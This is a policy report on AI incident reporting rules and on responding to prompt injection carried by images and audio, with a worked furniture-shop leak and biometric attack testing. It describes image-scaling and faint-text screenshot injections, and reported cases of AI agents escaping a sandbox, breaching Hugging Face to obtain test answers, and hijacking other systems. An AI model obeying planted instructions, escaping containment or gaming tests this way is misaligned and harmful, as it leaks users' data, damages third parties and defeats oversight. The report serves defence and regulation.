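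The three laws share a narrow definition, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines in detail. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but it applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

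An ordinary attack through a picture falls outside all four categories. It does not count as a model deceiving its developer, because the attacker is deceiving the model. Even if a picture made thousands of assistants send out private files, these laws would not require a report unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous. General state data breach laws could still apply.

China has the shortest deadlines. Under general cybersecurity rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report an incident, and most other network operators have four. A final report is due within 30 days after they have dealt with the incident. The rules cover only incidents rated "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)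 names China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's Interim Measures require providers of public generative services who discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities, but set no deadline in hours.

In 2022, India's CERT-In issued directions that require incidents to be reported within six hours. Its list of reportable incidents is unusual because it explicitly includes attacks on AI-related systems, though it does not mention types of input.

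The main deadlines compare as follows.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | First report | Later reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | No fixed schedule | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Under the Code, every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | August 2025 |
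| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, to a CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or within a month | 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 | Essential or important organisation, to a CSIRT or authority | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month later | Already, through national laws |
| GDPR | Controller, to the data protection authority | 72 hours | Missing details as they emerge | May 2018 |
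| SB 53 | Developer of a very large model, to California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No fixed schedule | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developer of a very large model, to the state | 72 hours | No fixed schedule | Beginning of 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Network operator, to the authorities | One hour or four hours | Within 30 days of dealing with the incident | November 2025 |

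### A hidden instruction in a product photograph

A hypothetical furniture shop in the Netherlands uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. A small software company built the assistant on a large American developer's model and sells it as an app with a cloud service behind it. The assistant can read pictures, look up orders and send email. An attacker uploads a photograph of a damaged chair, with a faint written instruction in the background to email recent orders to an outside address. The assistant sends out the names, addresses and purchases of 4,000 customers.

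The shop notices at 9:00 on a Monday and tells the software company at noon. Two laws set deadlines straight away:

- **The shop** is the controller of the data. Under the GDPR it has until 9:00 on Thursday to notify the Dutch data protection authority. It must also tell the 4,000 customers if the leak puts them at high risk, which depends on what the orders reveal and what the attacker could do with them.
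- **The software company** is the manufacturer of a product with digital elements, and an attacker has exploited a weakness in it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, its early warning is due at noon on Tuesday and its full notification at noon on Thursday. If it cuts off the assistant's access to orders on Wednesday, the final report is due two weeks later.

Small changes to the facts would change which rules apply. If the software company ran the assistant only as a website, with no app or other product, the Cyber Resilience Act might not apply. NIS2's list does not include a shop that sells only its own furniture, but it does include a marketplace where other traders sell their goods, if it is large enough. Such a marketplace would have to send an early warning by Tuesday morning if the incident was significant.

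Article 73 would not apply even after December 2027, because answering questions about furniture is not a high-risk use. For the same reason, the AI Act does not require the shop to tell the software company what happened. The American laws do not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The 4,000 records are also far below China's threshold.

The rules are hardest to apply to the model's developer. If it has signed the Code, it would have to decide whether the leak is a "serious cybersecurity breach", which it must report within five days, or an infringement of data protection rights, which it must report within 15. A leak of 4,000 addresses from one shop probably meets neither threshold. The developer may not hear of the leak, because neither the shop nor the software company has a clear legal duty to pass on the photograph. Yet only the developer could train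 the model to resist similar pictures, and the same photograph might work against other products built on the model.

The authorities might not learn much about the attack either. A GDPR notification covers the nature of the breach, the kinds and numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the response. The shop could truthfully write that "an external party caused an automated system to disclose order data", without mentioning an image. Nobody could then use such reports to count attacks made through images. Regulators could easily fix this by asking on the form what type of input the attacker used.

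### The Hugging Face breach

The first prominent test of the EU's rules came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The case involved no altered pictures or recordings, and nobody had tricked the agents with a hidden instruction, but it shows how the EU's definitions and deadlines apply to a real security failure.

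OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, it had switched off the filters that normally block them and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, then attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

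OpenAI notified the AI Office. Whether it had to is disputed, for two reasons.

Nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, so Fischer and Presta consider it arguable that the Act's definition does not cover the breach. The Code's five-day category for cyberattacks fits much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code.

The other question is whether the Act covers the models involved. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and most of the activity in the incident came from an internal model that OpenAI had never released. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects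 real systems.

The incident also involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is on sale in Europe, so OpenAI must report serious incidents that involve it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also think the incident was reportable, but they add that future ones may not be.

The case for a duty to report seems somewhat stronger if Sol was already on the market when the agents attacked. But if OpenAI had happened to use only the unreleased model, the exemption would have been much harder to get around, even though the victim would have suffered the same damage. Companies usually test their most capable models before release and with the fewest safeguards, so the exemption covers some of the riskiest work they do.

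The breach also shows a weakness in deadlines that start when a company "becomes aware". In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The Code's five-day period begins when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident, so a company that investigates alerts slowly gets a later deadline. Starting the period when the company should reasonably have known could reduce this advantage.

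### What the AI Office did next

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and requested more, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

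The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

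The reported case against the companies is about poor risk assessment during internal research, not late reporting. A decision might therefore clarify how far the research exemption extends but leave open what companies have to report.

OpenAI's other reports to the EU show how unclear the threshold is in practice. In September, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, the Commission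 told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Officials therefore cannot use the number of reports to measure how often things go wrong.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was not a multimodal attack either. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had known for about a month by then, and it reported the breach to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta describe. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

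Two delays make up those three months. A strict deadline would have shortened the month between discovery and notice, especially if it allowed an incomplete first report, as Article 73 does. Only better monitoring could have shortened the earlier weeks, when OpenAI did not yet know.

The case also exposes a gap in the AI-specific laws. Article 55 requires developers to report to the AI Office and SB 53 requires them to report to California, but neither requires them to notify an organisation attacked by their agent. A developer could report to every regulator on time while the victim's system remained open to attack. The same gap exists when an assistant follows instructions in a picture and attacks a third party. A duty to warn known victims directly, through a named security contact, would probably limit damage more than a shorter deadline for reporting to regulators.

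### Should companies report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the furniture shop's assistant had tried to email the orders and a separate program had blocked the message, the attack would have been a near miss. The AI Act would not require anyone to report it. The Code uses near misses for purposes such as identifying risks and deciding when a company must reassess its safety framework, but a near miss alone does not start a reporting deadline.

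Arnold and Llerena make the main argument for a lower threshold. If companies report only deaths and enormous losses, governments mostly learn what they would have read in the news. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on how much an event would change the authorities' understanding of the risk. Reportable events could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security measures. The argument is particularly strong for multimodal attacks, because every product that shares an encoder can have the same weakness, and a blocked attack on one company may be the only warning another gets.

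The European Commission takes the opposite view in its draft on Article 73. It wants the word "serious" to limit which incidents must be reported, because authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action.

Companies could send more reports than a regulator can handle. Suppose an assistant processes 100,000 pictures a day and every alert from its attack detector counts as a near miss. The pop-up detector that Zhang and colleagues retrained had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% before retraining and 38.9% after. At those rates, the assistant's company would send its regulator 1,100 or 38,900 mistaken reports a day. Küsters describes a similar problem inside OpenAI, where signs of trouble in the models' written reasoning were of little use because staff would have had to find them among millions of records.

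Counting only attacks that got past at least one safeguard and that a person has confirmed would remove nearly all of this noise. The furniture shop's blocked email would qualify, because the model followed the instructions in the picture and only the last control stopped the email. A picture that the first filter rejected would not qualify. Companies could report confirmed cases in batches, for example every quarter, and give totals for the rest. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which companies could combine and anonymise. They also warn that a company may test less thoroughly if every problem it finds creates a new duty, so they want minimum requirements for the tests.

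Reports can also help attackers, because a detailed description of an unfixed weakness is useful to anyone who steals it, and a central collection of them is a tempting target. Dozens of security specialists raised this objection in 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour rule. The final law lets the CSIRT that first receives a report delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries, but only in exceptional circumstances and on justified cybersecurity grounds.

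A stolen report of an attack through pictures or sound stays dangerous for longer than a report of most software flaws. A manufacturer can usually patch a software flaw within weeks, and the report is then of little use against updated systems. A doctored picture may keep working on several companies' models for months, because attacks can transfer between models and retraining is slow. It is also easier to reuse, since the thief only has to upload the file.

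But an early report does not need to contain the picture. To warn others, an authority needs to know what kind of input carried the attack, which tools the assistant misused and which control stopped it, if any did. The company can keep the picture under strict access controls and show it to investigators who need it. An attacker would learn little from such a report beyond what researchers have already published, and another company's security team could still use it to decide where to look.

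## How should an organisation respond to an attack made through an image or a recording?

An organisation should save the exact picture or recording that its AI system processed and withdraw any permissions that could allow further damage. It should also repair the product around the model, because it probably can't remove the weakness inside the model. These steps are much the same as after any other software breach. The main difference is that staff may see or hear nothing wrong with the file, and the file they open may not match what the model received.

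### Weaknesses in two real products

AI products often shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) described pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions after shrinking. Trail of Bits, a security company, used one to make Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. Similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another company's agent.

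Google acknowledged the research but saw a risk only for users who had manually disabled safeguards, according to a news summary by AllMind AI. In the calendar attack, the researchers used the default settings of a Zapier connector, which let the assistant use every tool without asking the user. Both accounts can be true, because the unsafe default was in the connector, not in Gemini. But someone who installs the connector may not realise that doing so turns off a safeguard. Trail of Bits does not mention a fix in its post.

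Two months later, Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a weakness in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it, as Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Chaikin found that text too faint for people to notice could reach the model through the screenshot and make the assistant misuse its browser tools. Brave reported the weakness to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Its timeline lists no reply from Perplexity and no fix.

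Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, and neither account reports that criminals had used the weakness. This is only slightly reassuring, because such an attack would leave little trace in a product that logs only text.

### Noticing an attack that staff can't see

After an ordinary breach, investigators can often find malware or a suspicious log-in. An altered picture leaves them much less evidence. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that such pictures are not malware and that antivirus software will not catch them. An employee of the furniture shop who opened the attacker's photograph might see only a damaged chair.

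The product's own interface can also mislead staff. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received a smaller version. Investigators need a tool that displays or plays the version the model received. Even that version may look or sound normal if the attacker used faint computed changes.

The system's actions are usually a better warning sign. The shop could set an alert for when its assistant sends order data to an address that does not belong to the customer. This requires no image analysis and works whatever caused the email. An attacker still searching for a working picture may also upload many similar ones. Jiang and colleagues list AdvQDet among tools that look for mismatched signals or suspicious query patterns, but it would be little help against someone who built the picture on an open model and uploaded it once.

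The most detailed public playbook is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Its sample procedure for prompt injection starts by scanning user inputs, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack templates, and ends if the scan finds nothing. A photograph has no text to match until software extracts it, so the shop's investigation could end at the first step. An unexpected tool call should start the procedure even if the scan is clean.

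Staff then have to establish whether the picture caused the problem. They can run it again on an isolated copy of the assistant with dummy tools, and compare the results with those for an ordinary photograph, such as one of a chair. They need more than one run, because a picture that works 30% of the time will fail in a single run 70% of the time. It will fail in all of ten independent runs only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

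Investigators also have to keep the file away from their own AI tools. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI software used for forensic analysis, and recommends using isolated environments. Even emailing the photograph to a colleague could restart the attack if an AI assistant reads the colleague's attachments.

### What to keep as evidence

A text log can often reproduce exactly what a text-only model received. For other inputs, the original file is only part of the evidence.

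| Input | Original | What the model received | Details that are easy to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The uploaded file, including its metadata | The resized or cropped picture | Version and settings of the resizing software |
| Recording | The uploaded audio | The converted audio, or a transcript if the model reads only text | Noise reduction, and where the software cut the recording |
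| Video | The uploaded file | The selected frames and sound | The time of each frame |
| Screenshot | Often no separate file | The screenshot | The web page's address and code at that moment |

A transcript made after the incident can't replace the audio, because a different program may transcribe only the harmless speech and miss the command that the model followed. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a later talk on the Trail of Bits research, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that attackers could exploit.

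Investigators also need the typed request, the developer's standing instructions, the exact model version, the raw answer, the filters' decisions, and every tool call with its result. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging most of these, but its main list of log fields includes "prompt_text" and "completion_text" and no field for a picture or recording. The prompt field can hold a "structured request", which might include the picture or only a link to it. If that link expires after a day, investigators can no longer use it to retrieve the picture.

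The Coalition also recommends copying the model's weights, which a company can do only if it runs the model itself. The furniture shop's supplier uses an American developer's model over the internet, and the developer may replace that version at any time. The supplier should therefore quickly run the picture through the model again and, if possible, have a contract that requires the developer to keep the affected version available during an investigation.

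A company can sometimes store only the original file and a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the version the model received, rather than full copies of both. If it also records the exact processing software, investigators can later recreate that version and check it against the hash. This works only if the software produces the same result every time, which the company should test before relying on this method.

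### Containing the attack

The shop should first withdraw the assistant's permission to send email, which stops the leak without destroying evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, but the shop should not wait for a manual copy while customer data is leaking. Automatic logging avoids this delay by recording evidence as the assistant runs.

Other containment measures can destroy evidence. For assistants with a memory, the Coalition's options include resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history. Staff should copy both first, because the memory may contain a false note that the attacker planted.

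If the attack can cause harm without tools, or nobody yet understands it, the company may have to switch off the affected input type. The furniture shop's customers could still type questions, and employees could look at photographs of damaged furniture themselves. The switch has to block pictures just before they enter the model, because removing the upload button would still let them in through PDFs, email attachments and video.

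Some products can't work without a particular input type. If a hospital stops its X-ray software from reading images, it needs enough radiologists to take over the work. A company that switches off voice input should give customers who cannot type another option, such as a phone line staffed by people.

Blocking the attacker's account or the original file is much less effective, because the attacker can open another account, and changing a single pixel gets an image past a blocklist that compares hashes.

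Someone on duty must have the authority to act. In the Coalition's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and they consult the legal team. An on-call engineer should be able to withdraw a permission at any hour without consulting a lawyer first.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to tell the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators can experiment on a copy to avoid altering the original.

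### Repairing the product

Retraining a model to resist one doctored picture is less reliable than patching software, because many similar pictures may still work. The more useful repairs are therefore usually made outside the model.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product does alter an image, it should show users a preview of the result. The company's strongest recommendation is to require explicit confirmation before an input such as text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

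This would have protected the Gemini CLI user, who was the victim of the attack. It would not protect the furniture shop, where the person asked to confirm in the chat would be the attacker. The shop's supplier should instead write ordinary code that lets the assistant look up only the signed-in customer's orders and send them only to that customer's registered address. The photograph might still manipulate the model, but it could no longer expose 4,000 other people's data.

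Staff also have to find every stored copy of the photograph. Copies may be in the assistant's memory, a search index or a folder of future training data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking which user inputs end up in training data, which would make copies in that folder much easier to find.

The supplier can then restore the service in stages. It might allow pictures without tools, then add order searches, and restore email last. The Coalition recommends closer monitoring during recovery and a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident.

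The attack should become part of a permanent test set, along with resized, cropped and reworded variants. The supplier would run the set before each release and at every other retest, because old attacks return. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that image scaling attacks on AI were already known before Trail of Bits applied them to modern products.

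Few people should have access to this set, and it should not contain images of customers' homes or faces. Testers can instead rebuild the attack on a neutral picture and check that it still works.

### Deciding whom to warn

Whom an organisation should warn depends on which component failed. If the model followed a plainly readable instruction, its developer needs to know. If the instruction appeared only after software resized the image, other companies that use the same software may be exposed, even if they use different models. The weakness was widespread, but Trail of Bits had to adapt its attack to each product's resizing method, so one image may not work everywhere.

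Products built on open models need particular attention. Scientific American reports on a study led by Lukas Aichberger in which altered pictures made AI agents follow harmful commands. The researchers needed access to the model to design an attack, but they could make one attack work on several open-source models. A company that finds such a picture should therefore warn the developers of related models, even if it has tested the picture on only one.

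Security teams often warn each other by sharing the hash of a malicious file or the address of an attacker's server. A hash is of little use for an attack made through an image or a recording, so the warning should describe the attack in words, as a report to an authority would. The company can share the file privately with the affected developers. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that removing personal data takes extra work, which discourages companies from sharing.

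From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers who find a vulnerability in a component to report it to the component's maker or maintainer. This could oblige the shop's supplier to warn the model's developer, though a model that a product reaches over the internet may not count as a component.

### How the playbooks compare

| Document | Main use | Status | Images, sound and video |
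|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook (January 2025) | Sharing information | Voluntary | Its definition of an incident does not mention input types |
| Coalition for Secure AI framework (November 2025) | Carrying out a response | Voluntary | A few examples, such as a road sign with tape on it, but text-based log fields |
| China's guide (September 2025) | Classifying incidents and responding to them | Guidance | The reported categories describe incidents, not inputs |

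The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (CISA, 2025) describes a guide that helps AI companies and users voluntarily share information with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners. The shop's supplier could use the guide to decide what to share, but would need other guidance to contain the attack.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, quotes the playbook's definition of an incident, which covers events that "actually or imminently" endanger an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or the information stored on it. The furniture shop's leak clearly qualifies, and a blocked attempt might. NIST plans to update incident response practices for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunctions. An attack through a picture can fall into both categories, since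 the assistant is first the target and then the cause of harm.

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework, which OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced on 18 November, is the most useful of the three during an incident. It assigns responsibilities and gives different containment measures for different kinds of system. A company could adapt it to multimodal products fairly easily by adding media files to the logs and another starting point to the prompt injection procedure. The Coalition now also lists a group on multimodal agentic security, which may produce more specific advice.

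China issued its guide on 15 September 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025). MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. It ranks incidents by factors such as how important the affected service and data are and how serious the business losses are. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reports that the guide also covers AI-generated misinformation.

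A severity ranking helps a company decide how many people to call in, but investigators who are told only that there was a "data leak" won't know to look for a photograph. Similar guidance may spread beyond China, because China's industry ministry contributed to the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

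### Keeping faces and voices as evidence

Keeping files as evidence of an attack can conflict with privacy law. A photograph of a chair may also show a child or a letter with an address on it, and a voice recording can reveal who is speaking. The GDPR generally requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Network security can be a legitimate reason for processing data under the GDPR, but it does not justify keeping every file forever.

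A large store of evidence is also a new target for attackers. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 pictures a day, averaging 3 megabytes each. Keeping them for 30 days takes about 9 terabytes, which costs little to store, but a thief who broke in could take three million pictures. That breach could be far worse than the attack the company was preparing for.

A workable compromise is to keep most files briefly and only the suspicious ones for longer:

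- The system encrypts every file and deletes it after a short period, such as 30 days. Staff have no routine access.
- An alert or a credible complaint moves the relevant files to a separate store. Two people must approve access, and someone reviews at fixed intervals whether the company still needs them.
- After deletion, the company keeps hashes, software versions and tool-call records for longer, with as little personal data as possible.

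How long a company should keep files depends on how quickly it detects attacks. If detection usually takes six weeks, deleting files after 30 days will destroy most of the evidence. The retention period should start when the model processes a file, not when the file arrives. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting retention goals when designing the system, which is also the best time to tell users about them.

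Blurring faces or disguising voices makes files safer to share, but it may also remove the attack. Investigators should keep the original under restricted access and check whether the edited copy still triggers the attack. Medical scans need stricter handling because they are health data, which the GDPR gives special protection. A hospital could keep the scans on its own systems and let the software company's investigators examine them there.

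### What a rule could require

A law could reasonably require four things: useful logs, regular drills, a way to disable an input type, and a contact for researchers.

The logging duty should be to ensure that, for a stated period, investigators can reconstruct what the model received and what the system then did. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it specifically requires input data only for remote biometric identification, and only when a search leads to a match. Someone who wears printed glasses to avoid recognition may produce no match, in which case the rule would not require the system to keep the most important picture.

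Drills should test whether people can use those logs. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and technical drills that measure response times. A company could put a harmless doctored picture into a test copy of its product and time how long staff take to notice the effect, find the file, recreate the version of the model that was running and turn off image input. For a small company, one drill a year, plus one after adding a new input type, seems more proportionate than quarterly drills.

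Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but it won't require a separate switch for each input type. Separate switches would let staff turn off one type of input when they suspect an attack, without shutting down the whole service. The software company should build them, since customers like the furniture shop usually can't, and the shop should know how to use them.

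A contact for researchers matters because outsiders may notice an attack first. The Coalition cites Capital One's 2019 breach, which affected more than 106 million people. The bank had logs but learned of the intrusion from an outside report. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, but it may not cover some services that run only as websites. Reports sent to the address also have to reach someone who can open a suspicious picture safely. Otherwise a warning may go unread, as could have happened when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a general inbox.

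## What has happened where similar duties already exist?

The closest precedent for testing multimodal AI is face recognition, where laboratories and government bodies limit how often an attack through a camera may succeed. These limits are workable, but there is little evidence on whether they have reduced fraud. The best evidence that a security duty reduces harm comes from US breach notification laws, and the estimated effects are modest. New York City's audit law for hiring software shows how a duty can fail. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits.

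### Masks, photographs and replayed videos

A bank that opens accounts online often asks for a passport photograph and a selfie, which software compares. An impostor can hold up a printed photograph of the victim, wear a mask, or play a video on another phone. Specialists call this a presentation attack.

The international standard for testing defences against it is ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its basic measure applies to each kind of attack separately:

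attack error rate = attacks accepted as genuine ÷ attacks attempted

Testers also measure how often the system rejects genuine people.

The standard sets no maximum for either rate, so others have chosen their own. *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide by the accredited test laboratory iBeta, gives iBeta's limits and those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* adds a limit for organisations that check identities remotely under the agency's guidelines.

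| Scheme | Attacks used | Attempts | Highest success rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta, Level 1 | 6 kinds, up to $30 of material each | 900 | 0% |
| iBeta, Level 2 | 5 kinds, up to $300 of material each | 750 | 1% |
| FIDO | 14 kinds, 4 of them tailored to the product | 2,100 | 15% (Level 1) or 7% (Level 2) |
| NIST, remote identity checks | Not fixed | Not fixed | Below 7% |

The iBeta rows cover tests of whether the system can tell a live person from a fake. FIDO's test also checks whether the system accepts an impostor as a particular person.

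The 0% and 15% limits apply to different tests, so they can't be compared directly. iBeta considers the FIDO route more rigorous, despite its higher limit, because it always includes sophisticated attacks and also tests ordinary accuracy. iBeta's Level 1 uses 150 attempts per kind of attack, so even if none succeed, the true success rate could be as high as about 2% by the 3/n rule. The attempts also involve only ten people, which makes the uncertainty larger.

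The choice of number is partly a policy decision. A draft of NIST's login rules proposed 15%, and FaceTec, which sells face verification software, asked for zero. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) settled on 7%, which they recommend for login and require for remote identity checks.

Other controls are also needed, because an attack that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The login rules impose a delay after at most ten consecutive failures and disable the biometric check after at most 100. They also allow biometrics only together with a physical device, such as a phone, so an attacker with a convincing mask still needs the victim's device.

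Unlike most AI rules, NIST's requirements differ by modality. Systems must detect presentation attacks on face recognition, should detect them on fingerprint and iris recognition, and must not use voice comparison for login.

### Video that never passes through a camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera by using a program that imitates a webcam to feed the software a deepfake of the victim. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover such injection attacks. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) addresses them. It is a provisional specification, initially valid for three years. Whether a product passes depends on which weaknesses the testers exploit and how difficult the attacks are.

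The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still under development in July 2026, according to Persona (2026), an identity verification company. The April 2025 working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), sets a pass rule that does not use an attack success rate. At the "substantial" level, testers spend 25 person-days on the product and try at least ten kinds of forged sample and two ways of injecting them. They score each successful attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it, on factors including the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it took.

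Suppose a proficient attacker needs five days to get a deepfake past the product, using public information, an ordinary computer and pictures from social media, and can then repeat the attack in half a day. If nobody supervises the check and the product is easy to obtain, finding the attack scores five points and repeating it scores another five. A total of ten makes the attack "basic", so the product fails. An attack that scores 40 or more might need several specialists, custom equipment and confidential documents. It would count as a residual risk, and the product could still pass.

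Testers need only make an attack work once and then reproduce it once. The product must also handle at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends that it reject no more than 15% of them.

This approach suits software attacks because an attacker who can easily retry cares more about whether an attack ever works than how often it does. But ISO/IEC notes that an attack's rating can change over time. If someone publishes a tool that automates a difficult attack, a product that passed two months earlier could now deserve to fail.

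NIST also sets no numerical limit for injected media. Identity services must test their detectors on the forged images and videos available, record how many the detectors miss, and give these figures to organisations that rely on the service on request. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

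### How products did in a government test

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how liveness detection products scored in a US Department of Homeland Security comparison. Only one of the 12 systems that just analyse the user's picture met the threshold for stopping attacks. Three of the six that also ask the user to do something met it. One of those three stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit on rejecting genuine users by one percentage point.

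Software that checks identity documents did no better. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of seven systems met the security target.

The best of the 12 came from Paravision, with a 1.7% attack error rate. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* mentions that its software had scored 0% in iBeta's Level 2 test. The versions may differ, but the two results suggest that scores depend heavily on the tester. Paravision did well in the government test and has an interest in promoting it, but it makes a fair point that iBeta publishes only that a product passed, while the government publishes scores. Those scores are anonymous unless a vendor identifies itself, so outsiders can't tell how many of the products that missed the threshold held a laboratory pass.

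### What made numerical limits possible?

ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns against relying too heavily on error rates. According to the standard, testers could easily define tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint from current materials. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would still not apply to a new material. Another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the rates, and even a slight change to hardware or software can make old measurements useless.

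Averages can mislead too. One system might block every attack of nine kinds but none of a tenth, while another blocks 85% of the attacks of each kind. The first has the better average (90%), but an attacker who finds the tenth kind can get in every time.

Testers have also had to work out much of the method themselves. Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical group, complained that the standard's 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little guidance on testing resistance to attack.

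Limits were possible anyway because the product only checks whether it is dealing with a live person and whether that person is the right one. Everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong result. Attackers have to make an object and present it, so laboratories can group attacks by cost and skill. The product can also lock an attacker out after a few failures.

None of this holds for a general-purpose model. It has no single wrong answer, its attackers may need only a file, and they can often practise on an open model without being noticed. A numerical limit is easier to justify for a narrow function within a larger product, such as a camera that unlocks a door.

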